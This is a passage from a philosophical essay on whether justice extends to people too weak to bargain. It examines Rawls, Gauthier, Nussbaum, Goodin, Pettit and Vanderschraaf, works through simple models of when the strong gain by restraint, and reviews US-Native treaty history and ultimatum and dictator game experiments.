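Rawls argues less fully for this threshold than he does about bargaining, and he admits that none of what he says for it is "literally argument". He offers it as the natural completion of his theory, since the parties in the original position have the same two capacities. He claims only that moral personality is *sufficient* for equal justice and leaves open whether it is necessary, though he says that we do not seem to owe strict justice to creatures that lack a capacity for it. He describes our duties to animals as duties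 of "compassion and humanity", much as Hume did.

### Barry's charge

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry charged Rawls with combining two incompatible theories. Barry thought the circumstances of justice, which Rawls took from Hume, belonged to a theory of justice as mutual advantage. The choice behind the veil of ignorance belongs to a theory of justice as impartiality, on which just terms are those that people would accept if they could not use bargaining power to their advantage.

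The two might conflict. In a mutual advantage theory, rough equality explains why even the strong gain from having rules, but in an impartial theory, strength is supposed to have no influence on the rules. Suppose a man is twice as strong as his neighbours. Behind the veil his strength gains him nothing, and he and his neighbours owe each other the same justice. Now suppose he is a thousand times as strong and can dominate them all. If rough equality is a condition of justice, he owes them none. It would be strange if a moderate advantage made no difference to what he owes them but an enormous one released him from justice altogether.

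The best reply is that the circumstances of justice determine *when* questions of justice arise, not to whom people owe justice. The text gives this reply considerable support. Rawls says he describes the circumstances to reflect the relations among people that "set the stage for questions of justice". He compares these circumstances to the dangers without which nobody would have occasion for physical courage. More than three hundred pages later, he takes up the question of who has a claim to justice and answers it without mentioning power. His treatment of later generations also supports this reply.

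Rawls also does not rely on equal power to explain why people obey. He accepts that a person can sometimes do best for himself by cheating while everyone else plays fair. Hobbes used a sovereign to solve this problem, and Rawls thinks mutual trust and a shared sense of justice can achieve the same result. In his account, children come to love parents who evidently love them, people come to trust associates who do their part, and eventually they become attached to just institutions that benefit them and those they care about. He thinks even constitutional government needs this sense of justice. Ordinary legal penalties do not cover many of the unconstitutional things that legislatures and heads of government can do, so leaders must be guided partly by what they think is morally permissible.

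### Does the reply cover people who can be dominated?

The reply works for someone who is weak among people who are otherwise roughly equal. The others already make conflicting claims on scarce resources, so questions of justice arise in her village. If she is a moral person, she then has the same claim as everyone else.

Equal moral standing also works as a ground for groups that others have subdued. Slaves and masters make conflicting claims, and a slave society, like South Africa under apartheid, can meet even the longer description of the circumstances of justice. The slaves are moral persons and therefore have a claim to equal justice, a premise Hart's argument lacked. Rawls later asks what reason for slavery the slaves might reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, and he clearly thinks there is none.

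The difficult case is a society in which one person can dominate all the rest. Under Rawls's longer description, the circumstances of justice do not hold there, and he says that without them there would be "no occasion for the virtue of justice". The people dominated would be moral persons with a claim to equal justice, but that claim would be worth very little because questions of justice would never arise.

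The comparison with courage does not help here, because nobody needs courage where there is no danger, while the subjects of an invincible ruler need justice more than most people do. They still want food and liberty, and he takes both from them. Only the ruler could say that there was no occasion for justice, and he would be making Hume's mistake of treating a rule as useless because it is useless to the strong.

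The shorter description avoids this problem. The subjects can make conflicting claims under moderate scarcity even if they have no hope of enforcing them, so questions of justice still arise. The original position can also deal with their case if we let the parties know that their society may contain such a ruler. Suppose the society has a hundred members, and if the strongest dominates, he gains 50 and each of the others loses 10. Someone with an equal chance of being any member would expect to gain 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 from the chance of being the ruler and lose 990 ÷ 100 = 9.9 from the chance of being a subject, so he would choose a rule against domination.

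This calculation would favor domination if the ruler gained more than 990. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls has the parties compare the worst result of each option, not the average, and choose the option whose worst result is best. They would then choose the rule against domination however much the ruler stood to gain, because the worst position under domination is a subject's.

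So the reply to Barry succeeds if the shorter description is the accurate one. Rawls can call rough equality a *normal* feature of the situations in which people argue about justice without calling it a necessary one. His later neglect of the condition suggests that he could do without it. But if he gives it up as a necessary condition, the equality premise no longer supports any part of his account of what people owe one another, and only describes the setting in which they usually work that out.

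Rawls's principles can show that the invincible ruler acts unjustly, but they don't give him a selfish reason to comply. Rawls thinks a person without a sense of justice also lacks any capacity for real friendship and trust, but he says explicitly that this is not a reason for doing what justice requires.

The reply also does less for people who permanently lack the two moral capacities, for example because of a severe brain injury. Rawls says that they "may present a difficulty" that he cannot examine, though he assumes it would not materially affect his account. He gives a person too weak to lift a hand a full claim to equal justice as long as she can understand what fairness requires, but he leaves open what claim someone has who will never understand it. Martha Nussbaum was less willing to set such people aside.

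## Does justice stop where mutual advantage stops?

Rawls put off the question of what people owe to someone who will never understand fairness. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier answered it in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he set out to derive morality from rational self-interest. He accepted that such a morality leaves some beings out. Animals, the unborn and "the congenitally handicapped and defective", he wrote, "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". In the same passage, which the economist Robert Sugden (2019) quotes in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Gauthier admits that the constraints he derives do not always match the "plain duties" of conventional morality. Gauthier did not think this counted against them. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, reports that he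 told readers to trust theory rather than intuition, and to ask what weight an intuition could have if morality is to fit within rational choice.

### Why bargainers keep their word

Gauthier takes up the Foole's question of why a selfish person should keep an agreement once it stops suiting him. Suppose two farmers each get 3 if they help with each other's harvest and 1 if they both work alone. A farmer who takes help and gives none gets 4, and the farmer he cheats gets 0. Each does better by not helping, whatever the other does, so two selfish farmers who see this will work alone, though both could have had 3.

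Gauthier's solution is that a rational person will become someone who keeps fair agreements with others who do the same. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) sets out two conditions for this to work. Everyone must do worse when all are unjust than when all are just, and people must be at least "translucent", meaning each has a reasonably good chance of telling what kind of decision-maker another is.

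Suppose a newcomer joins a valley of honest farmers, who help only people they think are honest and who judge character correctly with probability *p*. An honest newcomer gets 3 when they judge him correctly and 1 when they don't, for an average of 1 + 2*p*. A cheat gets 1 when they judge him correctly and 4 when they don't, for an average of 4 − 3*p*. Honesty has the higher average whenever *p* is above 0.6. Epicurus had warned the cheat that people might find him out afterwards, but in Gauthier's account people who recognize a cheat refuse to deal with him in the first place.

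Gauthier also holds that a fair agreement makes the smallest relative benefit as large as possible. A person's relative benefit is what he gains as a fraction of the most he could have gained. If one farmer could gain at most 10 from a deal and the other at most 20, and they can trade off these gains at a steady rate, each gets half of his maximum, 5 for the first and 10 for the second.

All this assumes that the newcomer needs his neighbours' consent. If he could seize a harvest worth 5, he would lose nothing if they refused to deal with him. Gauthier accepts near the start of the book that among unequals one party may gain most by coercing the other, and that on his theory this party would have no reason to refrain.

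The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. If one has warships and the other has canoes, the first has a reason to deal fairly only if trade benefits it more than plunder. *Right constraints?* (Lehning 1990) quotes Gauthier's claim that morals arise from "the rational agreement of equals", but by equals Gauthier means equals in reason. People with canoes may reason as well as people with warships and still be unable to protect themselves. The Melians argued at least as well as the Athenians, but this gave them no power over an invader who did not need their agreement.

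### What the proviso adds

Gauthier does not let people start a bargain with what they have gained by force. In a fable in the same book, masters who are tired of paying for coercion offer to free their slaves if the slaves agree to go on serving them. Both sides gain compared with slavery. But once the slaves are free, they see no reason to keep serving, because the terms had looked good only while the masters had power over them. Gauthier concludes that people will not willingly keep a bargain that started from coercion.

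Gauthier therefore adds a rule he calls the proviso, adapted from a condition John Locke placed on acquiring property. In its main formulation, as Lehning sets it out, nobody may better his own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. A person's situation is worsened if he fares worse than he would have in the other's absence. From this rule Gauthier derives a right to one's own body and abilities, and a right to compensation for damage that others do.

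The proviso would give Hume's powerless creatures some protection. It forbids a man to pull down a creature's hut for firewood, because he would gain by leaving the creature worse off than it would have been without him. It does not require him to feed a starving creature, which would have starved in his absence too. Gauthier accepts this consequence even among human beings. In one of his examples, a rich man may feast while a poor woman starves at his gate, and she may not take his crumbs if he would enjoy feeding them to his birds.

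But it is unclear why Hume's masters should respect the proviso at all. On Lehning's reading, these rights take effect when there is a prospect of mutual advantage, because people constrain themselves in order to enter a relationship that will benefit them. Someone who expects nothing from a relationship with the creatures has no such reason to constrain himself. Lehning also complains that the basic rights do not come from an agreement, even though the book is about morals by agreement. Gauthier says plainly that the agreement starts from them.

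The two difficulties make each other worse. If the proviso holds before anyone bargains, it ought to protect beings who cannot bargain. If it is only a condition of entering a bargain, the strong can ignore it with anyone they don't want to bargain with. Gauthier seems to need the first reading to condemn the masters in his fable, and the second to place the severely disabled outside the scope of justice.

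Gauthier also has an argument for the proviso that resembles Rawls's. As Lehning describes it, Gauthier imagines an ideal actor who does not know which person in society she is, and who would choose the proviso to stop others from gaining at her expense. But she does know that she has preferences and the ability to pursue them. If she thought she might turn out to be a child who would never be able to act on a plan, she would presumably want more than to be left alone. Deciding whom she might turn out to be therefore already decides whom the rules are for.

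Hermarchus and Hobbes excluded animals because animals cannot make agreements. Gauthier needs a different reason, because his agreement is hypothetical. As Eggers points out in *Applied ethics*, nobody expressly consents to a hypothetical contract, so such a theory does not exclude beings merely because they cannot do so. Peter Vallentyne explains, in a passage that Van Schoelandt quotes, that Gauthier's theory excludes animals, children, the severely disabled and future generations because they offer able-bodied adults nothing beyond what those adults "can obtain unilaterally".

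Vallentyne's last phrase shows how usefulness and power combine in this theory. A person must have something to offer that others cannot simply take. A slave may be very useful, but his master can get his labour by force. A physicist who cannot move may be no danger to anyone and still have a place in the bargain, because nobody can seize a theory he has not yet thought of. So mutual advantage theory does not have exactly the same boundary as the scope claim, since it includes some people who are much weaker than their neighbours, but only if their neighbours want something from them that they cannot get by force.

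### Who can contribute depends on the arrangement

In an article of 1990, the American philosopher Allen Buchanan distinguished justice as reciprocity, on which people have claims because of what they can contribute, from subject-centred justice, on which they have claims because of what they are like or what they need. One of his main arguments against reciprocity runs roughly as follows:

1. On the reciprocity view, only people who can contribute to a scheme of cooperation have claims of justice.
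2. Who can contribute depends partly on the scheme, and people can choose among schemes.
3. People can act unjustly by choosing a scheme that needlessly shuts someone out.
4. The person they wrong in this way is someone who cannot contribute to the scheme they chose.

If 3 and 4 are true, the reciprocity view is false, because a person has at least one claim of justice that does not depend on contributing.

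Premise 2 is hard to deny. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, observes that someone who cannot walk is disabled where getting around requires climbing stairs, but not where ramps are common. Someone who finds it hard to process large amounts of information might have been an ordinary worker in a society that mostly needed physical labor.

A mutual advantage theorist has to dispute premise 3. As Eriksson says, self-interested people would redesign their society only if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the changes cost. Suppose a ramp would let a man in a wheelchair do work that benefits his neighbours by 60. If the ramp costs them 100, they will not build it, and on the reciprocity view they do him no injustice. If a ramp becomes available for 50, he becomes a contributor with a full set of claims. It is hard to believe that his claim to justice depends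 on the price of a ramp.

The theorist could avoid this result by having people bargain before they choose a scheme, and by including everyone who could contribute under at least one scheme. That would include the man in the wheelchair but not someone who could not make a net contribution under any scheme, so Buchanan needs a separate argument for her. His alternative provides one only if we already accept that her needs or her nature can give her claims against other people.

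### Disability, nationality and species

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that justice extends beyond mutual advantage. She thinks that philosophers in the contract tradition have treated two questions as one: who chooses the principles of justice, and for whom they choose them. The choosers need to be able to reason and reach agreement, but it does not follow that the principles should benefit only them. Legislators, for example, can pass a law against child labour to protect children, who have no part in making it. Like Barry, Nussbaum suspects that Rawls kept too much of Hume's account of when justice applies.

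People with severe physical and mental impairments are the first of three groups that Nussbaum thinks contract theories handle badly. Some of them can do a great deal if schools and workplaces accommodate them, and others will always need more care than they can give in return. She argues that they all have a dignity that doesn't depend on being productive, and that society wrongs them if it postpones their claims until productive people have settled the basic rules.

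The second group is foreigners. A contract among nations has the same defect as one among individuals, since a poor country may have little that a rich one needs. Yet being born in the poor country can mean a much shorter and harder life. Robert Goodin made a related point in a 1988 article, which Eriksson discusses. Many foreigners helped to produce a country's wealth through chains of production, and some citizens, such as small children, did not. This counts against the argument, sometimes made, that people may favour fellow citizens because citizens cooperated to produce that wealth.

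The third group is animals. Hume and Rawls left them to compassion, but Nussbaum thinks compassion doesn't account for the wrongs people do to animals. We can feel compassion for a dog that is dying of an illness nobody could have prevented, but when someone tortures a dog, we also think that he has wronged it.

In place of a bargain, she proposes that everyone is entitled to a threshold level of certain capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be things that matter. They include bodily health, play, and some control over one's surroundings. For animals, she adapts the list to how each species lives.

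Critics can fairly ask where Nussbaum's list of capabilities comes from, and Gauthier would say that it comes from the intuitions he had asked readers to distrust. Nussbaum also assumes that people have a good deal of benevolence and can learn more, whereas Gauthier's bargainers care only about their own interests. She admits that her view is demanding. This is a problem if a theory of justice has to explain why selfish people would comply, but not if it only has to specify what they owe.

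### Power as a source of duty

Nussbaum argues that duty does not depend on power. Goodin goes further in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), arguing that the more power you have over someone's interests, the more you owe them.

Goodin begins with special duties that nearly everyone recognises, such as those of parents, doctors and people who have made promises. He rejects the usual explanation, that these people volunteered for their duties, because he thinks it fails in too many cases. A child born by accident has the same claim on its parents as one they planned, and a stranger walking past a pond has to pull out a drowning toddler though he never agreed to be a lifeguard. In each case someone's interests depend heavily on what a particular person does. If this dependence explains the duties, greater dependence should make them stronger.

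If Goodin is right, the scope claim reverses the relation between power and obligation. Hume's creatures are wholly in their masters' power, and Goodin sees this as a reason to think the masters owe them a great deal, including help when they are starving.

The obvious objection is that people are vulnerable to us in ways that create no duty. A man whose happiness depends on a woman accepting his proposal does not gain a claim to marry her, nor does a burglar whose plans depend entirely on the nightwatchman looking the other way gain a claim to his cooperation. Goodin needs some account of which interests count, and he cannot derive it from power. His principle works best for claims we already have reason to think legitimate. The toddler has a claim to rescue by somebody, and the stranger's power to rescue her explains why the duty falls on him.

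Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, objects to the power itself. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases, whether or not he ever does. A slave with a gentle master may go years without a beating, but he still has to keep his master in a good mood, and he does what he likes only because his master lets him. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree even in those years, because nothing checks the master's power.

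Lovett (2024) explains in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* that power over someone is an ability, which one can have without using. This is why Pettit would not accept Hume's laws of humanity as a substitute for justice. Even if the masters obeyed those laws perfectly, the creatures would still depend on the masters' permission. Pettit treats rough equality of power more as something justice has to create than as a condition that must hold before justice applies, though he does not require everyone to be equally rich or strong. A wife is safe from domination if she can leave her husband and the courts will back her, even if he is much stronger than she is.

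One trouble with this view is that the protection comes from other people, who might also misuse their power. Any ten neighbours could combine against an eleventh. Thomas Simpson argued in a 2017 article that republican freedom is impossible for this reason, since no law can remove the people's ability to gang up on someone. Pettit can reply that a master who needs nobody's permission differs from a mob that would first have to form and then get past the police. That seems right, but the difference is one of degree, whereas his definition seemed to offer a sharp line. The same problem affects the *Anonymus Iamblichi*'s remedy for the adamantine man, because a crowd strong enough to stop anybody is also a possible source of domination.

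Lovett raises a different problem for a related view, that coercion is objectionable because of inequality between people. Mugging the mayor is wrong even though the mayor has much more power overall than the mugger. Pettit could answer that the mugger dominates the mayor as long as he holds the knife. But surely part of what is wrong with mugging the mayor is that it hurts and frightens him, which would also be wrong between equals.

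### Duties outside justice

Christopher Morris, an American philosopher who has defended mutual advantage theory since the 1980s, softens its conclusions in two ways. First, he limits the theory to justice, which is only one part of morality. On this view, someone who neglects a severely disabled man may be cruel and callous without being unjust.

Sugden finds support for such a division in Hume's *Treatise*. Sugden sees no sign that Hume thought the duties of the rich to the needy, or of a father to his children, were weaker than the duty to repay a debt. He adds that the law in eighteenth-century Britain required parishes to support their destitute inhabitants from local property taxes. On Sugden's reading, justice differs from humanity only in the psychological cause of the feeling of obligation. Sympathy leads people directly to help the miserable, but they come to value property rules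 less directly.

This makes the scope claim much less alarming, but perhaps also less interesting. If duties of humanity can be strict and legally enforceable, and a poor man can claim relief under them, he has most of what people want from justice. If they lack these features, we are back to Zagorac's worry that the masters will be kind only when it requires little sacrifice. Gauthier can make less use of the distinction than Morris can, because he offered an account of morality as a whole and held that we can condemn coercion on rational grounds only in a context of mutual benefit.

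Morris's second suggestion is that beings who cannot bargain can get moral standing through people who can bargain and who care about them. Lucretius's neighbours did something like this when they agreed to spare each other's children. Life insurance shows how such a child might come to have her own standing. The father makes the contract and pays the premiums, but after his death the insurer owes the money to the child, and she can claim it. If neighbours can create claims of this kind, a child could keep her standing after her father dies.

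The insurance comparison helps less with someone for whom nobody took out a policy. Eriksson points out that most severely disabled children have parents who love them, but some outlive their parents and never find anyone else who loves them. She also agrees with critics who think it wrong for people's claims to justice to depend on who happens to be fond of them, even when someone is. Other writers suggest that disabled people contribute by giving love. Eriksson replies that relying on this contribution would put disabled people at the mercy of those they had to please, who could mistreat them without risk.

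Gauthier had his own reason for keeping affection out of the bargain. As Van Schoelandt notes, he saw that people who care about others can be exploited, because they may accept worse terms for the others' sake. A mother who will do anything for her disabled son is in a weak position to bargain with neighbours who care about neither of them. But Gauthier also warns, in *Justified Inequality?*, that contract theory carries the deep danger of leading people to think of all human relationships as contracts.

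### Vanderschraaf's game

Peter Vanderschraaf, an American philosopher who uses game theory, argues in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) that mutual advantage theory never had to exclude the helpless. In his view, its critics and many of its defenders have assumed a "Contribution Requirement" that only people who contribute to the gains from cooperation may share in them. He thinks a mutual advantage theorist can drop this requirement.

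Eriksson lists the four conditions that Peter Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice* (2019) gives for a system of justice as mutual advantage. First, people's interests partly conflict. Second, everyone who follows the rules does better than if nobody showed restraint. Third, each person expects others to stop restraining themselves towards her if she breaks the rules. Fourth, she expects them to keep restraining themselves if she follows the rules. These conditions don't settle whether justice covers a woman who can neither pursue her interests nor hold back from pursuing them, because she neither follows nor breaks the rules. They therefore don't exclude her, as the Contribution Requirement would.

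To show that self-interested people could include her, Vanderschraaf describes a game with many rounds:

1. In each round, chance pairs people up. One of them is the provider, who produces a good and decides how to divide it, and the other is the recipient.
2. Some recipients are active. They can accept the provider's offer or reject it, and rejecting it destroys the good for both.
3. Other recipients are inactive, as when someone is ill. They can do nothing, so the provider can keep everything if he likes.
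4. Everyone starts out innocent. A provider who gives an innocent person less than half, whether or not that person is active, becomes guilty.
5. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept offers from the innocent and reject every offer from the guilty, however generous.

Most people take all the roles at different times, so they do better if providers share with everyone than if they share only with people who can retaliate. Eriksson reports a case in which the provider meets only inactive recipients. He still gains from the rule of sharing with everyone if he is inactive himself more than 29.29% of the time.

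The same figure follows if a share *x* of the good is worth √*x* to whoever has it, and this man provides whenever he is not inactive. The whole good is then worth 1 to him and half of it about 0.7071, so under the sharing rule he loses 0.2929 each time he provides and gains 0.7071 each time he is inactive. If he is inactive a fraction *q* of the time, he gains overall when 0.7071*q* > 0.2929(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.2929. The square root reflects the ordinary idea that a hungry man gets more from his first loaf than from his second. If two loaves were worth exactly twice as much as one, he would have to be inactive more than half the time to gain overall.

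The inactive person can't punish anyone who neglects her, so other people have to do it for her. On the same figures, a provider who keeps the whole good gains 0.2929 once, then loses 0.7071 in every later round in which his partner is able to act. That loss deters neglect if the game goes on long enough, but only in a community where people find out who has neglected the helpless and keep track of it. An active recipient must also be willing to turn down a guilty provider's generous offer and go without.

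Eriksson's main objection is that selfish people could do even better under a third rule, under which they share with everyone except those who are *always* inactive. Suppose an ordinary person is the provider in half the rounds, and one in twenty of the recipients he meets is permanently inactive. He would gain 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2929, or about 0.007 a round, by keeping everything in those meetings, on top of the 0.7071 he gets when everyone shares. That is only about one per cent more, but a purely selfish person has no reason to give it up or, as Eriksson says, to help set up a system that punishes people for taking it.

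Mistakes might erase a gain that small. Suppose the same person is inactive in a fifth of the rounds. If others wrongly class him as a permanent case in more than about one in twenty of those rounds, the third rule leaves him worse off than sharing with everyone would. Selfish people who feared such errors would include the permanently helpless to protect themselves. Eriksson replies that it is usually easy to tell who is permanently and severely disabled. Even if she is wrong, the helpless would be protected only because others could not reliably identify them, and they would lose that protection when diagnosis improved.

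Van Schoelandt separates three objections that critics often treat as one: that a mutual advantage theory *cannot* protect the vulnerable, that it does not *guarantee* their protection, and that it probably *won't* protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first, since one example is enough to show that such protection is possible. Van Schoelandt concedes that there is no guarantee, and argues that defenders of mutual advantage must show that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. He leaves the third objection to further research.

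But Eriksson observes that with a suitable system of punishment, selfish people might keep up almost any practice, such as giving half their bread to the village cats. Vanderschraaf more or less accepts this. In the 2011 article he says that without the Contribution Requirement, a society might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman animals, and he concludes that the real threat to his theory is that it includes too much.

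Sugden explains more convincingly how such a practice might arise. He describes how, before the welfare state, workers in some British working-class communities took up a collection for anyone who was sick or injured. In his model, a worker who refuses to contribute loses his good standing and gets no help until he has contributed again. Sugden then adds some people who can never contribute, and a rule that they are always in good standing. If there are not too many of them, everyone who can contribute still has a selfish reason to, because he would lose his own insurance if he refused.

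Sugden denies that this makes the relationship with the helpless mutually advantageous. Two farmers might begin by helping each other, but nobody would begin such an arrangement with a person who could never help in return. He suggests that people who already maintain a scheme out of self-interest extend it to those who can't contribute through no fault of their own, because excluding them would seem inhumane. It is a small step from "everyone who isn't sick should contribute" to "everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can".

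Vanderschraaf could add a humane premise of this kind to his theory, but he has criticised Gauthier for something similar. Gauthier's bargainers begin with property rights, and Vanderschraaf objects that this assumes moral ideas that the bargain was supposed to produce. Eriksson thinks the same objection would apply to Vanderschraaf if he included the helpless because leaving them out seemed wrong.

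### Must a theory of justice give the strong a motive?

Vanderschraaf opens his book with two of Plato's questions, what justice is and why anyone should be just (Weithman 2021, *Justice & its motives*). He answers that justice consists of conventions, and that people follow them because each sees that doing so is in her interest. Margaret Moore explains that this kind of answer is attractive because nobody finds self-interest a puzzling motive. If Gauthier can show that moral rules further our interests, he can easily explain why we would obey them.

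Someone who wants one answer to both questions can reach a form of the scope claim in three steps:

1. A person has a duty only if he has a reason to do what it requires.
2. His reasons all come from his own aims.
3. Restraint towards people who can neither help nor hurt him serves none of the strong man's aims.

Gauthier accepts something close to this. Philosophers who start from equal moral status reject the second premise, since they think another person's standing gives us reasons whatever we want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them contractualists, to distinguish them from contractarians such as Hobbes and Gauthier, who start from mutual self-interest. The first premise is also open to doubt, because people often say that a man ought to have spared his victim without checking whether mercy would have served any of his aims.

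The third premise is true of some strong people and false of others. Restraint serves an aim of a master who is fond of Hume's creatures, but not of one who despises them. If duties depended on such aims, only the kind master would owe the creatures anything. Gauthier avoids this result by disregarding affection, but he must then say that neither master owes them anything.

His defenders can still ask what use it is to tell a man he is acting unjustly if that gives him no reason to stop. But other people also have an interest in whether he is acting unjustly. Neighbours must decide whether to shelter someone who has run away from him, and a jury must decide whether to convict him. A court trying a burglar does not ask whether the burglary was a mistake from the burglar's own point of view. A mutual advantage theorist might reply that the court can ignore that question because it is stronger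 than the burglar. That is true, but it explains only why the court can punish him, and he had already wronged the householder before anyone called the police.

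## When does a stronger party gain by restraint?

People who cannot resist the strong are safer if the strong gain by leaving them alone, whether or not the strong owe them anything. According to the reason claim, when power is roughly equal, even the strongest gain by restraint. Because this claim is about gains and losses, it can be checked with arithmetic and then against what very powerful people have done.

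### A single encounter

The following model is only an illustration. A strong party can take what a weak party has or leave it alone. Taking yields a one-time gain of *g*. Restraint yields cooperation worth *c*, such as trade or help. If the strong party takes, the weak party has a probability *p* of inflicting a loss of *L* in return, perhaps by burning down a house. Taking is worth *g* − *pL* on average, so the strong party does better by taking if *g* − *pL* > *c*.

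Let *g* be 10, *c* be 4 and *L* be 100. The stronger party gains by restraint once *p* exceeds 0.06, because a 6 per cent chance of losing 100 cancels the extra 6 that taking would bring. A weaker party that manages to retaliate only one time in ten is therefore still dangerous enough to be worth leaving alone. The two parties' power can be far from equal, but this result depends on the stronger party having a lot to lose. If guards and thick walls cut the possible loss to 20, *p* has to exceed 0.3.

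If *c* is 12 and *g* is still 10, the strong party gains by restraint even when *p* is zero. The weak party can do no harm but is worth more as a partner than as a victim, so usefulness can replace the power to harm as a reason for restraint. This is a counterexample to the premise that only rough equality makes restraint advantageous. But it holds only when the strong party cannot get the same benefit by force, as with the physicist's unwritten theory.

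The strong party also has to act on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong, so equality restrains people only if they recognize it. With the first set of numbers, an attacker who thinks *p* is 0.01 when it is really 0.2 will attack, although he loses 10 on average.

### Many encounters

Most neighbours meet more than once. Suppose the weak party still has no power to harm (*p* = 0), restraint brings cooperation worth *c* in every period, and taking ends the cooperation for good. The value of restraint then depends on a discount factor *d*, the fraction of its present value that a benefit keeps if it comes one period later. Restraint is worth *c* + *cd* + *cd*² + … = *c*/(1 − *d*).

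With *c* at 4 and *d* at 0.75, restraint is worth 16, more than the one-time gain of 10 from taking. At *d* = 0.5 restraint is worth only 8, so taking is the better choice. The two are equal at *d* = 0.6. Unlike an army that is only passing through, a patient strong party therefore has a selfish reason to spare a harmless neighbour.

This result depends on the strong party losing the victim as a partner. Suppose the strong party can take the 10 and then force the victim to provide service worth 3 in each later period. At *d* = 0.75, the forced service is worth a total of 9, so taking yields 19 and again beats restraint, even though free cooperation would have been worth more to the strong party in each later period.

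Greater patience can reverse the result again. At *d* = 0.9, restraint is worth 40, while taking yields 10 plus 27, or 37. Restraint is the better choice only because forced service is worth less than free cooperation. If the master could extract service worth 4, he would have no reason to hold back, however patient he was. Gauthier's slave-owners would likewise have had no motive to offer a bargain if coercion had been easier.

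Power may also change over time. With the first set of numbers, a party does better to keep the peace when *p* is 0.1, but better to take when *p* falls below 0.06. We would therefore expect a party that is growing more powerful to keep its agreements for a while and then stop.

### Treaties and battles

The United States grew much stronger than its Native neighbours during the nineteenth century. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why the two sides fought over land more often if both preferred a settlement to violence. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's summary of their findings, which says that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades.

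Anderson and McChesney explain the change by how difficult fighting was compared with negotiating. According to an article in The American Conservative, disputes were more likely to turn violent when fighting became easier, for instance because one side had better weapons, and more likely to end in a bargain when negotiating became easier, for instance because other tribes recognised a tribe's right to its land.

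Superior strength may not lead to more fighting. Suppose some land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the people living on it, and a war would cost each side 20. If each side has an even chance of winning, the settlers can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so they would pay up to 70 for the land. The inhabitants can expect 30 − 20 = 10, so they would accept anything above that. If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, they would pay no more than 30, and the inhabitants, who can expect to lose 14 by fighting, would rather give the land away than go to war. In both cases a deal is better for both sides than a war, and the settlers' extra strength only makes its terms worse for the inhabitants.

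Two studies of the treaties themselves fit this very well. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, summarises his analysis of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. He used software to compare their wording and placed them on a scale of harshness. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. Wood's economics thesis, *The elasticity of force* (1992), concludes that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid.

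A count of treaties overstates restraint. Treaties still far outnumbered battles in the 1820s, when Spirling finds the terms getting worse for the tribes. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes early treaties as a pragmatic choice by colonizing powers that could not defeat the tribes. After 1812, it says, poverty and pressure from settlers left the tribes little option but to sell their land, and officials often got their consent by fraud or duress. Its examples include the Lakotas' surrender of the Black Hills in 1877.

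Who paid for the later battles helps explain why they happened. According to Tierney, settlers who wanted land before the 1840s usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, which inclined them towards peaceful solutions. The Mexican War then gave the country a standing army. In the example above, suppose that arranging a treaty costs the settlers 15, even if the inhabitants ask no price. A treaty is then worth 85 to the settlers, and a war fought at their own expense is worth 70. If the army fights it for them at the taxpayers' expense, the war is worth 90. The risk of loss is a reason for restraint only when it falls on those who decide whether to fight.

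Anderson went further in a later book, arguing, according to a review for the Independent Institute, that Indian wars increased after the Civil War because a standing army needed someone to fight. If he is right, some of the violence came from the army's interest in having work, and there would have been less of it under a different military system even if the tribes had been just as weak.

Overall, forbearance declined along with the tribes' power to resist, which supports the reason claim. But this does not isolate power as the cause, because other conditions changed within the same few decades. More settlers wanted land, which raised *g*, and tribes became less valuable as trading partners and as allies against Britain, which lowered *c*. Any or all of these changes might have reduced forbearance.

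Spirling also concludes that institutional arrangements make little difference to a weak party facing overwhelming power. His evidence is an 1871 reform that took treaty-making away from the president and gave the House of Representatives more say over agreements with the tribes. The terms of those agreements hardly changed. But the reform only moved authority from one part of the stronger government to another. It gave the tribes no veto and no court that could enforce their claims, so it does not show that a veto or such a court would have made little difference.

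### Recipients who cannot refuse

Economists can separate power from other causes more easily in a laboratory, where they control what the weaker person can do. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) introduced the ultimatum game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. A proposer offers to split a sum of money with a recipient, who accepts or refuses. If the recipient refuses, neither gets anything. If both were purely selfish, the proposer would offer the smallest amount possible, since the recipient would prefer it to nothing.

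In practice, however, proposers offer 40 per cent on average, and most recipients refuse offers of 20 per cent or less, according to the meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations*. The finding has held up well. When Pecorino and Van Boening repeated the simple game of Güth and colleagues for a 2010 article, the median offer was half the money.

In the dictator game, the recipient has to accept whatever he gets. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) used real money to compare it with the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can refuse. Offers differed significantly between the games, even when the stake was doubled. The researchers concluded that fairness alone could not explain what proposers did in the ultimatum game, where some of the apparent generosity must have come from fear of a refusal. But *Dictator game giving*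 (Bolton, Katok and Zwick 1998) reports that even in the dictator game, 79 per cent of Forsythe's subjects with $10 to divide gave something, and 20 per cent gave half.

In a 1994 experiment, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues tested whether dictators gave money to look good to the experimenter. They handed each dictator an envelope of dollar bills and slips of paper, arranged so that the experimenters could not tell who had given what, a modest version of the ring of Gyges. Two thirds of the dictators gave nothing, but a third still gave something. Bolton and colleagues later found no effect of observation in their own experiment, and suggested that differences in the written instructions explained the disagreement.

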